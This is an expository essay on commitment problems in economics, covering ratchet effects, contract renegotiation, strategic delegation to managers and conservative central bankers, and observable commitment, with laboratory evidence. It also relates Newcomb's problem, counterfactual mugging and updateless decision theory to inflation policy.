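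A regulator might face two firms that would spend 100 and 101 if they made no effort to cut costs. If their first-period costs reveal which is which, the regulator will leave neither any profit in the second. By posing as the other, the more efficient firm could meet the second-period target with one unit less effort, which is worth about 1. If the second period has a weight of 0.8, the firm must gain at least 0.8 more in the first period by being honest than by posing. But the two firms are so alike that the less efficient one would want this reward too. It could match the other's cost in the first period, take the money and quit before the regulator imposed the tougher target.

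Separation can succeed with two types of firm that differ greatly, because the less efficient firm would need too much effort to match the other's cost. With a continuous range of types, every firm has neighbours almost identical to it, and Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme can separate them all. If the range of efficiency is small, the best simple scheme is a single cost target for everyone. The most efficient firms meet it with little effort, while the least efficient work harder than a fully informed regulator would want.

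A regulator who could commit would offer the best single-period contract in both periods, promising not to use in the second period what it learned in the first. Firms could then safely reveal their efficiency. An updateless regulator would follow this policy without a binding commitment, because the policy is best according to its prior beliefs. An ordinary regulator would use the information, so firms that expect this do not reveal it.

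### Ratcheting in factories and the laboratory

In 1931, the sociologist Stanley Mathewson collected workers' accounts of holding back output. In one department of a large American tyre plant, workers on piece rates pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. The workers then took care to earn no more than $7. Laffont and Tirole mention a report that garment workers at Levi's hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

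The ratchet effect is hard to measure, because workers who successfully hold back look like workers who can do no better. Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck looked for it in American farm contracts and found only limited evidence. In the laboratory, experimenters can assign talent and observe who hides it. The first such experiment, by Ananish Chaudhuri in 1998, found little ratcheting, perhaps because the game was complicated. David Cooper and colleagues found more in 1999 with Chinese students and factory managers, though both groups took time to learn that a good result would bring a harder target.

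Charness and colleagues tested the food-stand game with 159 students in France. The students played the owners and the talented workers, and a computer played the less talented workers. In a second version, each worker could choose between two owners, and in a third, each owner could choose between two workers.

| | Talented workers choosing high output in the first week | Owners charging the high rent after high output |
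| --- | --- | --- |
| One week only | 93% | – |
| Three weeks, no competition | 38% | 92% |
| Three weeks, two owners per worker | 100% | 30% |
| Three weeks, two workers per owner | 88% | 94% |

Without competition, most talented workers gave up money in the first week to hide their talent. After low output, owners charged the high rent only 12% of the time. Given how owners set rents, a worker who hid their talent in the first week and then produced high output could expect about 88 in total, compared with 72 if they had revealed it. Even so, four of the 14 talented workers chose high output every time.

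Competition nearly removed the effect, for different reasons in the two versions. A worker with a choice of owners could leave one who charged too much. When owners had a choice of workers, they replaced the worker 37% of the time after a low output, so holding back was not worthwhile. The experiment is strong evidence that people understand the incentive when it is simple. It also suggests that ratcheting is mainly a problem where workers or firms have few alternatives, as with a regulated utility or a worker whose skills are useful to only one employer.

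### Contracts that both sides want to change

A long-term contract may not solve these problems, because courts normally let the parties replace a contract if both agree, and one that was best when they signed it may later look wasteful to both of them. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that pupils will study on Monday. Once the pupils have studied, everyone would be happy to cancel the test, but pupils who expect it to be cancelled do not study.

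The same thing can happen with pay for performance. Suppose a project is worth 200 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works hard and 0.4 otherwise. The manager's satisfaction is the square root of their pay, minus 2 if they work hard, and they could get a satisfaction of 6 elsewhere. The employer cannot see how hard they work, and so offers 81 for success and 16 for failure. Hard work gives the manager

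0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 − 2 = 6,

and slacking also gives 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6, so the manager is willing to work. Average pay is 68, and the employer expects a profit of 160 − 68 = 92.

Once the work is done but before the result is known, the risk in the contract no longer serves a purpose. A guaranteed payment of 64 would satisfy the manager equally well and save the employer 4 on average. But a manager who expects this offer will slack, because slacking gives a satisfaction of 8 and working gives only 6. The employer might as well pay a fixed 36 from the start, for a profit of only 80 − 36 = 44.

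Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed that the parties can recover part of the loss if the manager randomises between working and slacking. The employer then does not know whether the manager has worked, and any safer contract that would attract a manager who worked would attract one who slacked even more. In this example, if the manager works with probability 3/4, the expected cost of overpaying a manager who slacked is just enough to deter the employer from offering less risk to one who worked. A manager who slacked switches to a fixed 36, while one who worked keeps the original contract. The employer expects 0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 44 = 80, which is 12 less than with commitment.

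Renegotiation can also undermine a contract once one party has revealed information. In Dewatripont and Maskin's main example, a firm insures itself against bad times, but the insurer can observe only how many people the firm employs. To claim a payment, the firm must keep employment below the efficient level for two periods. A healthy firm would lose more by doing this, so the requirement deters false claims. But after the first period's cuts, the insurer knows that the claim is genuine, and both sides gain if the firm rehires. If a healthy firm expects the second period's cuts to be dropped, it would lose less by making a false claim, so the original contract can no longer provide as much insurance.

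Dewatripont and Maskin point out that if the original contract can cover every contingency, the freedom to renegotiate can never help the parties ex ante, because the contract could have included any useful change from the beginning. The parties may therefore benefit from obstacles to renegotiation. For example, they can benefit if employment is hard to change after the first period, or if the insurer cannot observe how many people the firm employs in that period. They may even choose not to set up an accounting system that would reveal too much information too early.

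Renegotiation can also weaken threats. Mathias Dewatripont studied a firm that promises its workers high severance pay. Because dismissals would be expensive, the firm would keep production high if a rival entered, which might keep the rival out. But once a rival had entered, the firm and its workers would both gain by cancelling the severance pay, just as the chain store would gain by paying an outsider to release it from its promise to fight. If the firm and its workers have different information, they may not reach a new agreement at once, so the threat keeps some of its force.

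Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole applied the idea to rented goods in 1988. A long lease protects a tenant who values the good highly from later rent increases. But if the landlord sets the rent so high that tenants who value the good less refuse, the landlord will be tempted to offer them a cheaper lease afterwards. Hart and Tirole found that a landlord whose long leases can be renegotiated does no better than a seller who cannot commit to future prices, and so faces Coase's problem again.

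### Honest reports without commitment

The revelation principle let Myerson and Satterthwaite study every bargaining game by considering only mediators to whom the traders report honestly. It requires the mediator to commit to using each report only as promised. If the owner of the food stand asked workers about their talent in the first week, an honest answer would lead to a rent of 66. Without such a commitment, mechanisms in which people tell the truth therefore leave out some of the best achievable results, including those in which talented people sometimes hide their talent.

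In 2001, Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz found a replacement for the revelation principle that applies when a designer who cannot commit deals with one person. The designer still only needs to ask that person to name one of their possible types. The person must tell the truth with positive probability, but may have to lie some of the time. For example, a productive firm may randomise between revealing itself and imitating an unproductive one.

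Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, make honesty possible again by separating what the person reports from what the designer learns. The person reports to a device, which carries out the current period's terms and sends the designer a message that may be deliberately vague. For example, it might sometimes send the same message about a talented worker as about an untalented one. The worker no longer needs to lie, because the device conceals what the lie would have hidden. The designer can commit to a device for only one period and is then free to choose another. Choosing a device therefore means choosing how much the designer will know when making the next decision.

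*Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (Doval and Skreta, 2019) applies this method to Coase's seller. Doval and Skreta show that the seller's problem is formally related to the game that Strotz's consumer plays against his later selves. In each period, the seller considers how its later selves will use the information it leaves them. They find that no mechanism earns the seller more than posting a price in each period.

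## Owners who delegate to managers with other goals

People who cannot bind their own later choices can sometimes leave those choices to someone who wants something different. A government that would be tempted to create surprise inflation can appoint a central banker who hates inflation, and the owner of a firm can hire a manager who cares about sales as well as profit. The banker or manager then carries out the plan just by pursuing their own goals. Economists call this strategic delegation, a term that *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) traces to Schelling.

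### A firm that moves first

Suppose two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to produce without seeing the other's decision. The more they produce, the lower the price. If their outputs are q₁ and q₂, each unit sells for 1 − q₁ − q₂ more than it costs to make, so firm 1 earns

q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂).

Firm 1's best output is (1 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is (1 − q₁)/2. In equilibrium each produces 1/3 and earns 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of competition in 1838.

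In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg studied a firm that can commit to its output first. If firm 2 sees firm 1's output before choosing its own, it produces (1 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 then earns q₁(1 − q₁)/2, which is largest when q₁ is 1/2, and firm 2 produces 1/4. Firm 1 earns 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and firm 2 earns 1/16.

The leader's plan is not time-consistent. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/4, firm 1 would rather produce 3/8, which would raise its profit from 0.125 to about 0.141. If firm 2 expects this, it will not settle on 1/4.

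### Paying managers for sales

An owner can solve this problem by hiring a manager who wants to produce more than the owner would. John Vickers published a model of this in 1985. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* followed in 1987.

In a simple version, each owner publicly promises the manager credit for the firm's profit plus a bonus of b for each unit sold. The two managers then choose outputs at the same time. We can ignore the cost of the bonus to the owner, who can lower the manager's basic salary to make up for it. Manager 1 maximises

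q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) + b₁q₁,

and so produces (1 + b₁ − q₂)/2. Solving this together with the same equation for manager 2 gives

q₁ = (1 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3.

A higher bonus for manager 1 therefore raises firm 1's output and lowers firm 2's. The profit per unit is (1 − b₁ − b₂)/3, so owner 1 earns

(1 + 2b₁ − b₂)(1 − b₁ − b₂)/9,

which is largest when b₁ = (1 − b₂)/4. If only owner 1 offers a bonus, the best one is 1/4. The firms then produce 1/2 and 1/4, exactly as if firm 1 had moved first.

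If both owners can offer bonuses, each offers 1/5. Each firm produces 2/5, the profit per unit falls to 1/5, and each owner earns 2/25, or 0.08. This is less than the 1/9 that each would earn without bonuses. The following table shows why neither owner stops offering one. Owner 1's profit comes first in each cell:

| | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 adds a bonus of 1/5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
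| Owner 1 rewards profit only | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.071, 0.124 |
| Owner 1 adds a bonus of 1/5 | 0.124, 0.071 | 0.080, 0.080 |

Each owner earns more by offering the bonus, whatever the other owner does, but both earn less when both offer it, so they face a prisoners' dilemma. A bonus raises an owner's profit because it makes the rival firm cut its output. When both managers have a bonus, neither firm cuts back, and the extra output only lowers the price. Customers benefit, since total output rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

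Fershtman and Judd find that owners stay closer to rewarding profit alone if they are uncertain about costs when they write the contract, and move further from it if the two firms' costs tend to move together.

### Why price competition reverses the result

Now suppose the firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. Costs are zero, and a firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells 1 − p₁ + p₂/2 units. Without delegation, each firm charges 0.667 and earns 0.444.

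A manager who wanted more sales would cut the price, and the rival would respond by cutting its own. Owners therefore do better to penalise sales. If only one owner does this, its firm charges 0.714 and earns 0.446. The rival also raises its price, to 0.679, and earns 0.460, so it gains more from the commitment than the firm that made it. If both owners penalise sales, the best penalty is 1/11 per unit, and each firm charges 0.727 and earns 0.463.

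The results differ because rivals react differently to quantities and prices. When firms choose quantities, a firm that produces more induces its rival to produce less, so economists call quantities strategic substitutes. Prices are usually strategic complements, because a firm that charges more gives its rival a reason to charge more too. As Sklivas puts it, delegation makes quantity competition look more like perfect competition and price competition look more like collusion.

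This makes the theory hard to test against pay data, since both a bonus and a penalty for sales can fit it. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, estimated managers' contracts and did not confirm the model's predictions. The effects of sales and profit on pay varied widely across firms and industries, though most firms rewarded higher profit.

### A conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, applied delegation to the inflation problem. Society can gain by appointing a central banker who gives inflation more weight than society does. Recall the example in which natural unemployment is 6%, the target is 4%, and discretion produces 2% inflation for no benefit. Suppose the banker cares w times as much about inflation as the public does, and has the same discretion. If a shock would raise unemployment by s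 points, inflation is

2/w + s/(1 + w).

The first term is the inflation bias, which shrinks as w grows. The second is the banker's response to the shock, which shrinks too. The public's average loss, judged by its own weights, depends on how large the shocks are:

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Loss with shocks of 2 points | Loss with shocks of 4 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
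| Same as the public's | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Twice the public's | 1 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Three times | 0.67 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Ten times | 0.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The best weight is about 3.2 times the public's with shocks of 2 points and 1.9 times with shocks of 4. Rogoff proves that the ideal weight is always higher than the public's but never infinite. A banker with the public's weights already responds to shocks as the public would like, so making the banker slightly stricter does almost no harm to that response and immediately reduces the inflation bias. If the banker is already extremely strict, little bias remains to remove, and a little more flexibility would help a good deal after a shock.

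Rogoff's solution assumes that the government will leave the banker alone. Suppose the banker's weight on inflation is three times the public's and a shock raises unemployment by 4 points. The banker allows inflation of 1.7% and unemployment of 9%. Once wages are set, the public would prefer inflation of 3.3% and unemployment of 7.3%. A government that can overrule the banker will want to do so after such a shock, and people who anticipate this will expect higher inflation.

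In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995), Lars Svensson proposed instead that the government give the bank an inflation target equal to the ideal rate minus the inflation bias. In the example, a bank with the public's weights would get a target of −2%. The bank overshoots by 2 points, so inflation averages zero, but it still responds to each shock by half the shock's size. The average losses are 3 and 6, the same as under the best contingent rule. Carl Walsh's proposed contract, which fines the banker in proportion to inflation, has the same effect. Svensson's result holds in this form only if high unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. His scheme also requires the bank to seriously pursue a target that everyone expects it to miss.

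Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, describe a case where a strict banker is still useful. If wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts, they build the bank's expected response into wages, so the inflation bias varies with what they have learned. A fixed target can remove the average bias but not this variation, whereas a greater dislike of inflation reduces both. Rogoff's banker gives inflation the same weight after every shock, but according to Dupraz (2026), real central banks typically concentrate on output after a temporary supply shock and give inflation more weight after a persistent one, because they worry about expectations.

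### Contracts that nobody else can see

A manager's bonus works by changing what the rival does, so it seems that the rival must know about it. Suppose firm 2 believes that manager 1 has a bonus of 1/4, and therefore produces 1/4. If the contract is secret, owner 1 can drop the bonus without affecting firm 2's output. Manager 1 then produces 3/8, and the owner earns more. Firm 2 can foresee this, so the only equilibrium is Cournot's, with each firm producing 1/3. A public contract is no better if the owner can secretly replace it.

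Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proves a general version of this. Secret contracts cannot add Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract fully solves the usual problems of motivating the agent and that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. Contract terms that exist only to motivate the agent or share risk may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, an owner who cannot watch a salesperson at work may have to pay a commission. A rival can work this out without seeing the contract, and knows that the owner does not want to remove the commission secretly.

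Secret contracts can also make threats credible without contradicting Katz's negative result. The chain store's plan to fight was already part of a Nash equilibrium, but the store would not carry it out if the rival entered. If the store has secretly hired a manager who will lose money by sharing the market, the manager would carry out the threat. The store has no reason to cancel the contract, because in equilibrium the rival stays out and the contract costs nothing. But the rival stays out only if it believes that such a manager is in charge, and in another equilibrium it believes otherwise and enters. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* studies games of this sort in which both players can sign secret contracts.

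*Commitments with Third Parties* considers an owner and an agent who sign a contract and can then both bargain with an opponent and with each other. In that case, even a public contract can never make the owner better off than acting alone. To benefit from hiring the agent, the owner must be able to stop communicating with the agent or keep the agent from communicating with the opponent.

Field evidence on the role of disclosure is limited but fits the theory. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Bloomfield found signs that firms adjust their production when rivals disclose that they pay managers for revenue, but found no similar evidence for contracts that rivals kept secret.

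### A small chance of misreading the leader

Observability can fail in a subtler way. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asks what happens if the follower sees the leader's act with a small chance of error. An example comes from Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, who also tested the theory. The leader either expands output or holds back, and the follower either gives way or stands firm. The leader's payoff in German marks comes first:

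| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does. The follower then stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's action before choosing, the leader expands, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 4.80.

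Now suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's act that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will expand, it should treat any report that the leader held back as an error and give way. But a leader who knows that the follower will give way regardless prefers to hold back, for 6.40. So the leader does not expand for certain in any equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomisation is the one from the simultaneous game, in which the leader holds back and the follower ignores the report. The same argument applies to any error rate above zero.

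Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding mixed strategies. The example has another equilibrium, in which the leader expands 99% of the time. A report that the leader held back is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent between giving way and not. The follower gives way after 49% of such reports and after every report of expansion. The leader's expected payoff is 4.78, only slightly less than with perfect observation. They also gave a theory of how players select among equilibria, under which players select this one.

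Which equilibrium is more plausible remains open. In Bagwell's, both players strictly prefer their own action, while the other equilibrium requires both players to randomise at exactly the right rates. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) gives Van Damme and Hurkens some support. It shows that with any number of players, and for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game survives approximately when the noise is small.

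A small cost of observing the leader can reduce the value of commitment as much as noise does. A follower who is certain what the leader will do gains nothing by checking, and once the follower stops checking, the leader has no reason to keep to the plan. Morgan and Várdy show in *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) that in many standard games the payoffs are then the same as if nobody could observe the leader. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, and it can also do so if followers choose how closely to look. For the second case, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium in which the leader earns more than with perfect observation.

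Huck and Müller had 120 students in Berlin play the game above for five rounds, with a new partner each time. One group always got a correct report of the leader's act, another got a wrong report 1% of the time, and a third got a wrong report 10% of the time. They later added a ten-round session with 10% errors.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders expanding in the first round | Leaders expanding in the last round |
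| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's equilibrium described the behaviour of many inexperienced leaders when errors were common, but experienced leaders moved away from it. Followers mostly acted as if the report were accurate. After a report of expansion, they stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to count on this. The results are strong evidence that a little noise does not destroy commitment in practice. They are weaker evidence for Van Damme and Hurkens's exact equilibrium, which is distinguished by how followers respond to a report that the leader has held back, because followers seldom saw such reports.

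### Delegation in the laboratory

Huck, Müller and Normann tested the model of sales bonuses with 72 students, who played owners and managers for 15 "years". The market was the one described above with all quantities multiplied by 60. Each year the owners publicly chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added the equilibrium bonus. In two versions of the experiment the managers then set output four times a year, and in the third only once.

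Owners chose the bonus only 18%, 16% and 27% of the time in the three versions. Their reluctance made sense given how managers behaved. When only one manager had a bonus, that manager should have produced 28 and the other 16. In the version where the same two firms met every year, the managers produced 24.3 and 23.0 on average. Managers without a bonus refused to hold their output down to 16, even though this reduced their own pay.

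The working paper of 2000 reports what this did to the owners' profits in that version. Each cell shows the prediction first and then the observed average:

| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival adds a bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner rewards profit only | 400, 416 | 260, 272 |
| Owner adds a bonus | 450, 293 | 290, 253 |

The bonus was worse in both columns, although in theory it is better in both. The same was true in the other two versions, so the prisoners' dilemma disappeared. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers disliked earning less than their counterparts and punished the aggressive firm. They caution that behavior might be closer to the theory when firms have different costs, which make some inequality unavoidable.

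Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, found that owners also failed to set cooperative incentives in a game with strategic complements, where such incentives would be optimal in theory. The agents in that game already cooperated more than the equilibrium prediction, so owners may have had less to gain from these incentives.

Delegates can also affect a game without committing anyone. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, although the delegate was not a commitment device. This may be because refusing an unfair offer would also have hurt the delegate, who was not to blame for it. Responders who used a delegate under an arrangement the proposer could not observe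 got less than when they played for themselves, because people expected delegates to accept tough offers.

### Preferences that nobody chose

Selection can give managers the same goal that an owner would. Suppose that managers differ in how much they care about sales and that the more profitable ones are copied more often. If each manager can see the other's attitude, the same calculation as for the bonus shows that a taste for sales worth 1/5 per unit is the only one that no slightly different taste can displace. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved in 2007 that in almost every game, some distortion of a player's true payoffs benefits the player through its effect on opponents, so evolution will not in general produce people who simply maximise their own success.

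Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, also in 2007, allowed any preferences to arise and varied how well people could see them. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, so the two firms produce 1/3 each. If everyone can see them, a stable outcome must be efficient for the players, because otherwise newcomers could treat the existing population exactly as its members treat each other but cooperate among themselves. Two such newcomers would each produce 1/4 and earn 1/8, more than firms with a taste for sales of 1/5 earn against each other, so the newcomers would spread.

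### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Owners can deliberately do what these newcomers do. Suppose each owner can sign a public contract to produce 1/4 if the other firm has signed the same contract and 1/3 otherwise. If both sign, each earns 1/8. If one refuses, the other firm produces 1/3 and the owner who refused can earn at most 1/9, so both prefer to sign. These contracts give each firm half of the monopoly profit at customers' expense, whereas unconditional bonuses led the firms to produce more than Cournot's firms do.

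Fershtman, Judd and Kalai showed in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that public contracts with agents can make any efficient outcome of a game the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. But conditional promises raise a logical difficulty. If two people each promise to cooperate exactly when the other does, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to do the same as the other and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* examines the widespread intuition that players who could see each other's strategies would cooperate in a prisoners' dilemma through such promises.

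Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet avoided the difficulty in 2010 by making each commitment depend on which commitment the other player has chosen, as the contract above does, instead of on what the other player will do. They proved that in any two-player game, suitable commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Using a device is voluntary, since each player may still play the original game without one. The supported outcomes include bad ones, so the players still have to settle on a good one. The theorem also assumes that each player can see which device the other has chosen and that neither can change devices afterwards.

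## Newcomb's problem and commitment in economics

A manager's bonus can change a rival's output only if the rival learns about the contract or works out that it exists. In Newcomb's problem, the other party predicts what someone will do, with no contract involved. William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Some economists think governments face the same problem when they decide how fast prices should rise.

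### Two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a person chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
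| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If the opaque box contains $1,000,000 with probability p, taking it alone has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

An evidential decision theorist lets p depend on the choice, because taking one box is a sign that the predictor expected it. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is worth a × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth

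(1 − a) × $1,001,000 + a × $1,000.

Taking one box and taking both have the same expected value when the predictor's accuracy, a, is 0.5005, so one box is the better choice even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the example of a predictor who is right 75% of the time in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The expected value is then $750,000 for one box and $251,000 for both.

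Before the predictor makes its forecast, the two theorists agree that taking one box is the ex ante optimal plan. Either would sign a contract to forfeit $2,000 for taking both boxes, provided the predictor will know about it. Without such a contract, however, a causal theorist abandons the plan and takes both boxes when they arrive.

### Choosing the whole policy first

Wei Dai described updateless decision theory on the web forum LessWrong in August 2009, though *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post did not yet use the name. Dai treated the agent as a computer program whose input is everything it remembers and observes. The program compares the consequences of each output it could give for that input. A predictor that runs the same program on the same input must get the same output, so the consequences of the choice include what the predictor finds, even if the predictor ran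 the program yesterday.

The program also compares outputs by their expected value across all the worlds it considered possible at the start, including those its observations have since ruled out. Often this leads to the same choice as updating first and then choosing, as with the walker's forecast. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. The program must state the probability that each ball drawn will be red, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. The best rule, chosen before any draw, is to answer 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and so on, just as a person who updates on each draw would.

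McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version. Write f for a policy, E for a possible history of the world, U(E) for its value, and M(f, E) for the probability of that history if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy with the largest

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it has received. Dai's first version compared outputs only for the input at hand. It could therefore get stuck as Ruth and Sam did when each chose left because the other would, and choosing the whole policy at once avoids this.

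Most of the difficulty is in calculating M. The agent must know how predictors and similar agents would have behaved if its own policy had been different, which is partly a question about what follows logically from what. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition" and called it an open problem.

### A debt to a coin that landed the other way

In Newcomb's problem, an updateless agent and an evidential theorist both take one box. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a problem in which they choose differently. A predictor that never lies tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. You had never heard of the game, and you will never play it again.

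Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying only loses $100. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, points out that causal and evidential theorists both refuse at this stage, although both would have agreed beforehand. Paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads, and it is no evidence that it did. An updateless agent pays, because it still gives heads and tails equal weight when it rates its policies. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains, learning that the coin landed tails changes nothing for such an agent.

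If an insurer had offered the same terms before the toss, almost anyone would have signed, and nobody would call signing irrational just because the coin then landed tails. The customer would have to pay because a court would enforce the contract. The mugger's victim has signed no contract for a court to enforce. Nesov considers a contract with a third party that would cost you $1,000 if you refused to pay the mugger. This would work, but only if you knew about the game in time to sign.

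The two farmers who faced hail had a similar problem when the forecast came before they had agreed to share the harvest. Two updateless farmers, each sure that the other reasons the same way, would share after the forecast as if they had agreed to beforehand.

A reader of Nesov's post suggested an everyday case. Two lottery tickets are left, and one will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour spends $100 of his own money on one for you, and it loses. Many people feel that they should pay him back. That feeling may come more from friendship than from the logic of counterfactual mugging, because you will meet him again and he would probably have given you the prize without first asking whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

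Another reader imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. Suppose you will meet the rival with probability p and the mugger otherwise. Being a refuser is then worth $10,000 × p and being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), so refusing is better if p is above about 0.33. An ordinary agent who has met the mugger can ignore the rival, but an updateless agent must consider how likely each seemed before it met either. There is no reason to expect the rival, so this is a weak argument for refusing. But the example shows how heavily the advice depends on the prior, which may describe a stage that never took place. Gul made the same objection to the prior in game theory.

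### The government's two boxes

Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982), in *Rational expectations of government policy*, applied Newcomb's problem to economic policy. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". The inflation game from Kydland and Prescott shows why. Suppose the government can choose only between inflation of 0 and 1, and the public expects one or the other. With the same formula as before, the government's losses are:

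| | Public expects 0 | Public expects 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation of 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Inflation of 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Zero inflation corresponds to taking one box, and low expectations correspond to a full box. The outcomes rank in the same order as in Newcomb's problem. Surprise inflation is best, followed by expected low inflation, then expected inflation, and finally low inflation when people expected more, which causes a recession.

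Under discretion, the government reasons like a two-boxer. When it acts, people's expectations are already fixed, like the contents of the box. Inflation of 1 then reduces the loss by 1 if people expected 0 and by 2 if they expected 1. People who understand this expect 1, so the loss is 2.5 instead of 2.

An evidential government would consider how well the public predicts its choice. If the public is right with probability a, the average loss is 4.5 − 2.5a with zero inflation and 1 + 1.5a with inflation of 1. Zero inflation is better only if a is above 0.875. This threshold is much higher than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because the gain from being trusted is small compared with the loss from an unexpected recession. Ziegler (2020), in *Newcomb dilemma in development management*, uses payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0 for a central bank deciding whether to expand the money supply. If the public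 predicts the bank correctly 70% of the time, holding back has an expected value of 6.3 and expanding has an expected value of 3.7. With these payoffs, an accuracy of 0.56 would be enough to make holding back better.

### Where the likeness fails

These calculations assume that the public would have predicted whichever policy the government chose. Rational expectations do not guarantee this, because they make expected inflation equal actual inflation only in equilibrium. If people expect 1 and the government unexpectedly chooses 0, an economist concludes that the public was wrong and reads the loss of 4.5 from the table. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is assumed to be accurate about one-boxers as well as two-boxers. The inflation game becomes a Newcomb problem only if we also assume that the public can predict what the particular government it faces will do.

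Ziegler reports a different objection from Arif Ahmed. The central bank knows whatever the public uses to forecast its decision, such as past decisions and published data. Once the bank has taken this into account, its own choice gives it no further evidence about what people expect. An evidential bank would then expand the money supply, just as a causal one would, and there is no dilemma. The objection is strong if people forecast from public records, but weaker if journalists and traders understand the governor's character better than the governor does. Ziegler accepts that it may work for central banks but thinks it fails for firms whose rivals try to predict their research plans.

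A central bank can also look at expectations directly, through surveys and bond prices, so its position is more like a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory closely related to the updateless one, discusses this variant. Someone who can see the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and an evidential theorist now agrees with a causal one that they should. Yet almost everyone who leaves the $1,000 finds a million in the other box, while most of those who take both get only $1,000. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 because it rates policies as if it had not yet looked. Likewise, Ahmed's objection does not affect an updateless bank, because the bank chooses its policy as if it had not yet read the records it shares with the public.

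Fear of losing the public's trust gives real central banks another reason to avoid surprise inflation, one that even a causal decision theorist would accept. Newcomb's problem excludes such reasons because the choice is made only once.

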